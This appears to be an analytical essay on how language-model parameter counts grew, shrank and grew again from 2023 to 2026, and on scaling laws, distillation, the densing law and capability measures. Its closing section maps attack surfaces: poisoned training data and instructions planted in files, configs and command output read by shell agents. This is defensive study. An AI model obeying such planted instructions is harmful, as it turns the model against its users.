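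They favoured two explanations for the gap. The first was that a model of up to about 20 billion parameters could be trained on a single server, while anything larger required costly engineering to spread the work over several, which was only worthwhile for much larger models. The second was that anyone who wanted to beat GPT-3 had to build a model of similar size. They expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it has. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) lists recent models of 27 and 30 billion parameters from two Chinese developers, Alibaba and Z.ai.

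### The fall of 2023 and 2024

Growth stopped soon after Epoch's data end. According to Erdil, the largest frontier models of December 2024 had around 400 billion parameters, less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. If sizes had kept doubling every 10 months after GPT-4, they would have reached about 8 trillion by then (Erdil rounds this up to nearly 10 trillion). On these figures, sizes halved about every 10 months in the 21 months after GPT-4, as fast as they had doubled between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

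The evidence is strongest for open-weight models. The two that ranked highest on a widely used quality index at the time were Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Both are dense models smaller than GPT-3, and both outscored the original GPT-4.

How much closed models shrank is uncertain, because it depends on the sizes of both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are themselves uncertain. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is a ninth of GPT-4's reported size, but Li's factual-recall test puts GPT-4 at about 620 billion and GPT-4o at about 390 billion, a fall of little more than a third. Some reduction is very likely, because prices fell and speeds rose in 2024, and developers had strong reasons to train smaller models on more text and serve them cheaply. A ninefold reduction is much less certain.

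### The return to growth

Model sizes began to rise again in 2025. Alibaba was among the first Chinese developers to pass a trillion parameters, with Qwen-3-Max-Preview in September 2025, according to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026). DeepSeek followed in April 2026 with V4 Pro. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, matched V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters with LongCat-2.0.

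Moonshot then released a model much larger than either. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, with 104 billion active, in 93 layers. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that each token passes through 16 of 896 experts and that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026.

The table lists these models and some later ones. Estimates for closed models have their own column, and a blank means the table gives no count.

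| Model | Release | Disclosed total | Disclosed active | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | | | 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed report) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | | | 200 billion (100–400 billion) |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | | | 2.0 trillion (0.61–6.3 trillion) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | |
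| GPT-5.5 | By April 2026 | | | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1 trillion) |
| GLM 5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion | | |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | |

Erdil estimated the size of GPT-4o, and Li estimated the sizes of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The size of GLM 5.2, Z.ai's largest model, comes from Santos de Moura and colleagues, and the size of Mistral Large 4 comes from Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

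The newest entry is Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight model. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) gives both of its parameter counts. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists a 2.22-terabyte file for the version that stores each parameter in two bytes, which implies 1.11 trillion parameters, consistent with the figure in ABC Money's title.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is no larger than Kimi K3. Moonshot's announcement calls it "3T-class", and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it about 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, the same as for K3. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* attributes the upgrade to much more computing in post-training, the stage after initial training on text. The models that Mistral and Amazon released after Kimi K3 have close to a trillion parameters. The largest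 disclosed size in the table therefore did not change between July and December 2026.

Active counts have grown too, but from a low base, and every one in the table is below GPT-3's 175 billion. A model's total count can grow while its active count stays the same. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this Korean model raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 and kept the active count at 33 billion. Its experts are the same size as DeepSeek V3's, so 64 more in each of roughly 60 layers add about 170 billion parameters to the total.

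### Fitting a line to the recent models

From DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3, the total parameter count doubled every 9 months. The doubling time is 13 months if the measurement stops three months earlier, at V4 Pro, and 11 months if it continues to December 2026, with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro still the largest models in the table.

Fitting a line to more models should reduce this dependence on the endpoints. Santos de Moura and colleagues list the sizes and release dates of 15 flagship open-weight models from December 2024 to June 2026, three from each of five Chinese developers. A least-squares line through all 15 gives a doubling time of 21 months. Release date accounts for only 8 percent of the variation, and the 95 percent interval for the slope runs from halving every 19 months to doubling every 7 months, so these 15 models alone do not establish that sizes grew.

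Kimi K3 came out a month after the last of the fifteen models. Adding it shortens the estimated doubling time from 21 months to 12, but the interval still includes zero growth.

Growth rates differ just as much between individual developers. Model size doubled every 6 months at MiniMax, every 10 at Z.ai and every 13 at Alibaba, measured from the first to the last of each developer's three models, although Alibaba's second model was larger than its third. Moonshot kept its Kimi K2 series at a trillion parameters from November 2025 to June 2026 and released K3 five weeks after the last K2 model. Measured over those five weeks, its models doubled in size every 24 days.

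The 9-month figure from DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3 and the 21-month figure for the 15 flagships differ partly because the first describes the largest open-weight models and the second describes the typical flagship. The first is needed for claims about what the most ambitious developers can build, while claims about what most organisations will download and run need a figure closer to the second.

### Mixed architectures and bad data points

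A trend line that combines dense and mixture-of-experts models can show very different growth rates depending on which models are compared. From GPT-3, a dense model, to Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model released eight months later, size doubled every 2.5 months. From Switch Transformer to DeepSeek V4 Pro, released more than five years later, size did not grow, since both models have 1.6 trillion parameters.

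Epoch ran into the same problem. In its data, language models above 70 billion parameters seemed to get smaller over time, but the decline disappeared when Epoch removed Switch Transformer and another early mixture-of-experts model. Fitting total and active parameter counts separately solves this, with a dense model's single count included in both fits.

Rumours distort growth estimates more, because a two-point calculation gives them as much weight as a published configuration. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, sizes doubled every 10 months if GPT-4 had the reported 1.8 trillion parameters, or every 18 months if it had the 620 billion that Li estimates. Calculating from Erdil's estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o to the 10 trillion rumoured for Claude Mythos two years later gives a doubling time of about four months, as in Epoch's data, but that calculation starts near the low point of 2024 and ends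 with an unconfirmed number.

Over a short period, even small reporting errors can look like growth. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had 2.7 trillion parameters, and The Tribune reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had 3 trillion. A trend calculated from these two figures would show Moonshot's models doubling in size every 21 months, although the two models are the same size.

A model's parameter count can also change because its developer packages it differently. NVIDIA (2026) lists the August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.65 trillion parameters, against 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek's report, and describes the release as including an attached module that speeds up text generation. Both sources list 49 billion active parameters. An early outside estimate put Kimi K3's active count at 50 billion, less than half the 104 billion that Moonshot published. Analysts who replace estimates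 with disclosed figures have to refit the growth trend, which is rarely done for old charts.

### Projecting sizes from the machines that serve them

The simplest projection extends a fitted line. Starting from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026, a doubling time of 13 months gives about 10 trillion in July 2028, and a doubling time of 9 months gives about 18 trillion. Such a projection does not explain why growth should continue, and in 2023 it would have failed within months.

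In 2026, a forecaster published a much more aggressive projection based on hardware limits. If a model's parameters are spread across the fast memory of too many machines, each token takes too long to generate, because its data has to pass through the machines one after another. A model that customers will find fast enough therefore has to fit in the fast memory of a few machines.

NVIDIA's GB200 rack, a cabinet of chips that works as a single machine, has 14 terabytes of such memory. The forecaster sets aside half of it for parameters and leaves the rest for intermediate results from the conversations in progress. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, two racks hold

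2 × 14 terabytes × ½ ÷ ½ byte ≈ 28 trillion parameters

The limit of two racks follows from a target of 80 tokens per second. The forecaster assumes that generating several tokens at a time triples the speed, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass through the model. A GB200 rack needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so it needs 12 to read the half that holds parameters. Reading the intermediate results adds 12 milliseconds in total, however many racks there are. Two racks therefore need 36 milliseconds, just under the 37.5 available, and three would need 48.

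More memory does not always raise the limit. The successor rack, GB300, has 20 terabytes but takes 36 milliseconds to read them, so only one rack meets the target and the limit falls to 20 trillion parameters. The forecaster expects NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, to take about 13 milliseconds. That would allow four racks and 83 trillion parameters in 2027, and larger Rubin Ultra racks would raise the limit to 442 trillion in 2028.

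Memory sets only an upper limit on model size, because a developer also needs enough compute to train the model. Training compute is roughly six times the active parameters multiplied by the training tokens. For a model that stores eight times as many parameters as it uses per token, the forecaster uses 120 training tokens per active parameter as the most efficient ratio. The assumed budget for a 2026 model is 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, which gives 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total.

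| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Total parameters | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 8 | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 8 | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 30 | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

On this path, model sizes double every 5 months from 2026 to 2028. The forecaster then expects growth to slow to a doubling every 14 months, with models reaching 1,400 trillion parameters in 2031.

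A shortage of training data more than doubles the projected size of the 2028 model, from about 110 trillion total parameters to 240 trillion. The forecaster assumes that a developer can collect 200 trillion different tokens, about six times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. The most efficient 2028 model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times what is available. The forecaster splits this shortfall evenly between a larger model and repeated data, giving the model 2.1 times as many parameters and training it on the data 2.1 times.

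### Objections to the 240 trillion

Most of the jump in 2028 comes from the assumption that developers will go from storing 8 parameters for each active one to storing 30. At a ratio of 8, the same compute and data would give about 75 trillion parameters. The higher ratio is realistic, since DeepSeek V4 Pro already stores 33, but it may not help when data is scarce. The forecaster acknowledges that a model with more experts needs more training tokens to benefit from them, and the projected 2028 model would have to be trained repeatedly on the same text.

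*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports in its subtitle that mixture-of-experts models "overfit more to repeated data", meaning they learn the peculiarities of the training text and do worse on new text. If that holds for very large models, developers short of data have a reason to choose fewer experts and fewer total parameters. The result may not carry over, because the paper's models are far smaller, with at most a billion active parameters and about nine stored parameters for each active one.

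The ratio of tokens to parameters is also uncertain. For a model that stores 30 parameters for each active one, the forecaster assumes 240 training tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on about 670. At the assumed ratio, the same compute would have trained a model with about 82 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. DeepSeek may have accepted less efficient training to get a model that is cheaper to run, but other developers have the same incentive. Critics of the projection also argue that the most efficient ratio itself rises with compute, which would also mean smaller models that need even more data. Their evidence comes from experiments about a millionth the size of the projected training runs.

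The memory calculation also slightly overstates how many parameters fit. The 4-bit version of Amazon's Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes for 1.11 trillion parameters, or 4.5 bits each, presumably because the file also stores scaling factors and keeps some parameters at higher precision. At that rate, two GB200 racks hold about 25 trillion parameters. The projected path still stays well below the memory limit in all three years.

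A more serious problem is that the method gives high numbers for past years. For 2024 it gives a little over a trillion parameters, while Erdil estimated 200 to 400 billion for the leading models. For 2025 it gives 7.2 trillion, while Musk's figure for Grok 4 is 3 trillion and Li's estimate for GPT-5 is 2 trillion. The forecaster thinks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was probably close to the projected size for 2025, which is possible, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size. The 10 trillion for 2026 is a calculated value, so it cannot confirm the rumours of 10-trillion-parameter models.

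Cost is the remaining objection. In 2024, Erdil calculated that a model of about 100 trillion parameters would cost around $3,000 per million output tokens on the hardware of the time. He guessed that most customers would get better results by paying for longer reasoning from a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters. The forecaster's price for the 240-trillion-parameter model is lower, at $165 per million output tokens, because it would run on newer chips and use only a thirtieth of its parameters for each token. If the newer racks arrive on time, the price may no longer rule out such a model, but Erdil's point about smaller models would still apply.

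### Huawei's range and Erdil's forecasts

Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, gave a much lower range in September 2026. He expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to aim for models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, according to Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture*. To grow from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to that range by September 2028, models would have to double in size every 6 to 13 months. The extended trend lines, at 10 and 18 trillion, fall within his range.

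Liao has an interest in predicting large models, because Huawei was launching a computer architecture that it says can train models of up to 40 trillion parameters, the top of his range. His statement is also about the sizes laboratories will aim for, and a laboratory can train a huge model without finding it worth serving. Still, he is well placed to know what his customers want, and his range is consistent with recent growth. The 240 trillion figure is six times the top of his range, though part of the difference may be that American developers have more compute than Chinese ones.

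In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 slightly later than that, in August. Grok 4 has more parameters than GPT-4 if Musk's figure is right. Li estimates that GPT-5 has 2.0 trillion parameters, barely more than the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4, and the estimate's uncertainty interval extends far below 1.8 trillion.

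A fairer comparison uses the same method for both models. Li's test estimates that GPT-5 is about three times the size of GPT-4, and that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, is more than twice the size of GPT-4. The forecast was probably right, though these estimates don't prove it because their intervals overlap.

Erdil also gave a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release. Tenfold growth in three years means doubling every 10.8 months, which is close to the recent pace of the largest open-weight models, so a forecast near even odds still looks reasonable. If the three years start with GPT-5, growth will have exceeded tenfold if a frontier model passes 20 trillion parameters by August 2028, ten times Li's estimate for GPT-5. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, and the top of the estimate's interval,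 15.1 trillion, is also below 20 trillion.

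## Checking whether size tracks capability

The belief that bigger models are more capable comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. These laws support only the claim that if two models are trained in the same way, the larger one predicts text better. Training methods have changed so much since 2022 that size is now a poor guide to which of two models from different years is more capable.

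### Loss, parameters and training text

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and about 2.3 when *p* is one tenth. Researchers average the loss over text the model did not see in training.

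Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving vocabulary tables out of the count. When training text was plentiful, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put parameters and text into one formula:

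*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. A larger model reduces only the second term, so extra parameters hardly help a model limited mainly by a shortage of text.

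Both parameters and tokens use up training compute, which, as before, is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Two of the six operations go into making the prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

### How the best split changed

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size, with size *N* growing as *C*⁰·⁷³ and the amount of text *D* only as *C*⁰·²⁷, where *C* is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

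*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the same paper's exponents, which show loss falling slightly faster with more data than with more parameters. The two are consistent when loss is minimised for a given budget. If loss falls quickly with extra text, a small amount is enough to keep the text term in line with the parameter term, and the rest of the budget can go into parameters. In the formula above, the best size grows as *C* to the power β/(α + β), so a higher β favours larger models.

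Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between model size and training text. They took the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, varied model size within nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted a formula for loss to the results. The three methods found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. Parameters and text should therefore grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

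They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. Developers lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and recorded losses during the run. A run partway through its schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Most of the earlier models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

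The new rule passed a direct test. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. This is only one comparison at large scale, and Hoffmann and colleagues noted signs that their rule overestimates the best model size for very large compute budgets. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work that also found parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality.

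### The 20-token rule

Chinchilla has 20 training tokens per parameter. If *D* = 20*N*, then *C* = 120*N*², and the best size for a given budget is

*N* = √(*C*/120)

Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. By the rule, that compute would have suited a model of about 230 billion parameters trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. The table shows the same calculation for other dense models. The token counts for Llama 3 and OLMo, an open research model, come from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), and the other counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

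| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size that suits the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 230 billion |
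| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 351 | 29 billion |

Megatron-Turing, the model that prompted talk of a new Moore's law in 2021, was about six times too large for the compute used to train it. Much of the growth in that period therefore used compute inefficiently and raised capability less than the parameter counts suggested.

Llama 3 and OLMo depart from the rule in the other direction because the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. For every token Meta and its users generate, Llama 3 70B needs less than a third of the computation that a 230-billion-parameter model would.

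### The square-root rule for growth

The best model size is proportional to the square root of compute, so it doubles half as often as compute does. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. At fourfold growth, the best size doubles once a year. At fivefold growth, it grows by √5, or 2.24 times, a year and doubles every 10.3 months. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 would have given a doubling every 7 months at fivefold growth.

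The same arithmetic explains why the four-month doubling of 2018–2022 could not last. Doubling every four months is eightfold growth a year, which would require compute to grow 64-fold a year at a constant 20 tokens per parameter. The compute used to train notable language models grew only about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, by Epoch's estimate. Model size could grow almost as fast as compute while developers kept training on around 300 billion tokens of text. Once they increased the amount of text as well, size had to grow more slowly.

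A doubling every 10 months is close to the recent growth rate of the largest open-weight models, but the match is partly coincidence, because the rule applies to active parameters and that growth rate is for total parameters.

If the rumoured 10-trillion-parameter models exist, they are almost certainly mixture-of-experts models with far fewer active parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a dense model of that size would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, which is ten times the compute that the hardware-based projection assumes for 2026.

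### Why smaller models became more capable

Meta's models show how much capability can rise while size stays nearly constant. The scores below are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 |
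| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 122.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 127.4 |

The scores of Meta's models with 65 to 70 billion parameters rose by almost 18 points in less than two years, while making Llama 3.1 almost six times larger raised its score by 3.5 points.

Erdil gives several reasons why frontier models shrank after GPT-4. The move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's made the best model for any budget smaller. Demand then rose sharply after ChatGPT, so running models became a large part of their cost, and developers trained small models for much longer than they would under Chinchilla's rule. Erdil cites Llama 3 70B as an example, since it used more training compute than Llama 2 70B without having more parameters. It scores 9 points higher on Epoch's index.

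Erdil believes distillation also helped. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, for example on text the large model has written. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, but neither has confirmed it. If they did, the small models still depended on larger ones that customers may never have seen.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give developers another incentive to keep models small. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for every visible one, the cost of each token matters far more. The gain in capability from reasoning can be large. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the reasoning version scored 144.8 on Epoch's index, against 139.0 for the other.

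The last cause is synthetic data. A developer can spend compute on having models write and select high-quality training text instead of on a larger model. Total compute then rises while the model's size and its ratio of tokens to parameters stay the same.

Outsiders can check the effects of longer training and of reasoning in open-weight models. For closed models, they have to infer all of these causes from price, speed and general economics. Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because developers could switch to Chinchilla's rule only once and because larger models probably make better use of long reasoning.

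### GPT-4.5 and the larger models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size. Many observers saw it as a disappointment, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

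GPT-4.5 was the best model without reasoning on Epoch AI's index. Its score of 137.6 was 8 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. Scaling up had improved models about as much as before, but reasoning had improved them more and at a lower cost.

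GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with a score of 150, although Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute for its initial training on text than for GPT-4.5. Transformer attributes this partly to a shortage of chips. Continuing the earlier pattern would have taken 10²⁷ operations, which You estimated would occupy about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He did not expect a run of that size before 2027. The hardware-based projection assumes slightly more than that for 2026, so the two outside estimates differ on whether such a run has already happened.

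Kimi K3 is the clearest case from 2026, because Moonshot disclosed its size, 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 157.3 on the index, 6.3 points above Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot had released three months earlier. DeepSeek made almost the same gain without a larger model. The August release of V4 Pro scored 155.2, which was 5.9 points above the April release. Size may well have helped K3, but it wasn't the only way to improve that much in a few months.

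Li estimates the size of closed models from how many facts they recall, and these estimates can be compared with the index. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models recalled a similar share of Li's facts, 68 to 72 percent, while their index scores rose almost 7 points. GPT-5.5 recalled 82.6 percent, and Li estimates its size at 4.7 trillion parameters, against 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4, but it scored only 2.2 points higher on the index. The intervals around the two size estimates overlap, so the increase in size may be smaller than it looks. Still, GPT-5.5 seems to have grown the most, and it gained less on the index than GPT-5.2 did over GPT-5.1.

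Claude Fable 5 led the index with a score of 162.5 in the data Epoch accessed on 1 September 2026. Li estimates its size at 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The best models of 2026 are therefore probably large, but no public comparison isolates how much of their capability comes from size.

### The densing law

To try to measure how fast small models are catching up with large ones, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

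To calculate effective size, the researchers first trained small reference models, of 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for loss on the benchmark answers. Because small models mostly score no better than guessing, they used well-trained open models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. Finally, they converted each tested model's score into a loss, then calculated the size of reference model that would reach that loss when trained on a trillion tokens.

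They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date doubled every 3.3 months, with an R² of about 0.93. Their example is MiniCPM, a model with 2.4 billion parameters that matched Mistral 7B four months after the larger model's release. The researchers work at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, and the university lists the MiniCPM series among the team's products. They therefore have an interest in density as a measure of quality, although they warn that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models.

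Later models allow a rough check of the law. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 with the same 671 billion parameters as V3, scored 139.7 on the Epoch index. If capability per parameter doubles every 3.3 months, a model with about 42 billion parameters should match that score thirteen months later. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.0 with 35 billion parameters. This result is consistent with the law, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

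Two weaknesses in the method make the law easy to misread. The reference models are tiny, so estimating a large model's effective size requires extrapolating far beyond them. The calculation also assumes that the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens, regardless of how many the tested model was trained on. Training the same design on 15 trillion tokens therefore raises its density without improving the design, so part of the measured trend is growth in training compute.

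The main criticism comes from Li, who argues that skills can be compressed into fewer parameters but facts cannot. If the densing law applied to facts, scores on Li's recall test should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month at a fixed size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with an interval that includes zero. Li then compared the recall scores with developers' published scores on other benchmarks.

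| Benchmark | Models | Variation explained by size | Monthly gain at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's recall test | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

Among models of the same size, those released a year later score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond but almost no higher on factual questions. SimpleQA is a useful check because Li did not design it, though the check covers only ten models. The densing law therefore seems to hold for reasoning but not for stored knowledge. An agent that can look facts up may not need to store many of them, so this limit matters less for agents than for models that answer from memory.

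### What to measure instead

Epoch AI calls training compute the best available predictor of broad capability. It estimates 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3's figure gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, so the trend fitted well at that point. But the measure can go wrong. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite using less compute for initial training. A useful figure has to include the compute used for reasoning training and synthetic data, which developers rarely disclose.

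The capabilities index measures results directly. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The second trend ends with GPT-4.5, because Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model. The index has no natural unit, so it cannot show that capability "doubled", and 14 points a year cannot be compared directly with a doubling time for size.

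METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, a quantity that can double. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

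The task set limits how long a time horizon can be measured, because it must contain tasks that the model often fails. If the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a model completes most of them, the curve crosses 50 percent somewhere beyond the longest task, so the data show only that the horizon is at least 16 hours. Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, and skilled people have to work for days on each one to time it. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in the set, so a long horizon in programming does not imply an equally long one in other work.

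### How far a parameter count can stand in for capability

Parameter counts work best for comparing models that one developer released together. In the first LLaMA series, the index rose at every step from 96.0 at 7 billion parameters to 109.7 at 65 billion. In the Llama 2 series, however, the 34-billion-parameter model scored a point below the 13-billion-parameter one. Size is a less reliable guide when comparing models from different developers. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, scored 151.0, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 149.2 four days later, although their intervals overlap.

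These families also give a rough idea of how much size contributes to progress over time. A tenfold larger model scored about 14 points higher in the first LLaMA series, 15 in Llama 2 and 8 in Llama 3.1. The largest open-weight models have been doubling in size every 9 to 13 months, which is 1.9- to 2.5-fold growth a year. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase, that growth would add between 2 and 6 points a year, while the best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year.

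This estimate is crude. It applies the gains of 2023 and 2024 to much larger reasoning models, and most models at the top of the index are closed, so their sizes may have grown faster. But even at the higher exchange rate, size would have to grow about tenfold a year to explain the whole rise, and neither the disclosed counts nor Li's estimates show growth close to that.

A parameter count is a good proxy for how many facts a model can store and how much memory it needs, but a weak proxy for reasoning, and a very weak one when comparing models released years apart. Li's estimates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are almost the same, at 2.2 and 2.0 trillion parameters, but GPT-5, released four months later, scored 12.5 points higher on the index.

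## Mapping what an attacker can reach as models gain access

The harm an attacker can do through a model depends largely on what the model is connected to, so two companies can run the same model and face very different risks. An attack-surface map lists one system's connections: what enters the model, what the model can access, and what can leave.

### Drawing the map

Some of an attacker's entry points exist before anyone uses the model. Debar and colleagues trace six flows of data into a language model: training text, smaller data sets that adapt a finished model to a task, ratings from human reviewers, users' conversations and feedback, prompts, and documents the system looks up. An agent also takes in results from its tools and the notes it saved in earlier sessions, which are called its memory.

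For each entry, the map should record who can write to it. Anyone can publish a web page that ends up in training data, although one attacker's pages will be a tiny share of the total. Debar and colleagues therefore think planted text is more likely to distort answers on a narrow subject than to damage the whole model. A company that adapts a downloaded model also inherits the data of everyone who trained it earlier, and often cannot find out what that data was.

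Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed list in *INFUSE* for agents that use a shell (a program that runs typed commands). They planted malicious instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, command output and archives, and tracked 12 kinds of text that an agent reads while it works. Some of that text, such as error messages, appears only after the agent runs a command, so nobody can check it before the task starts.

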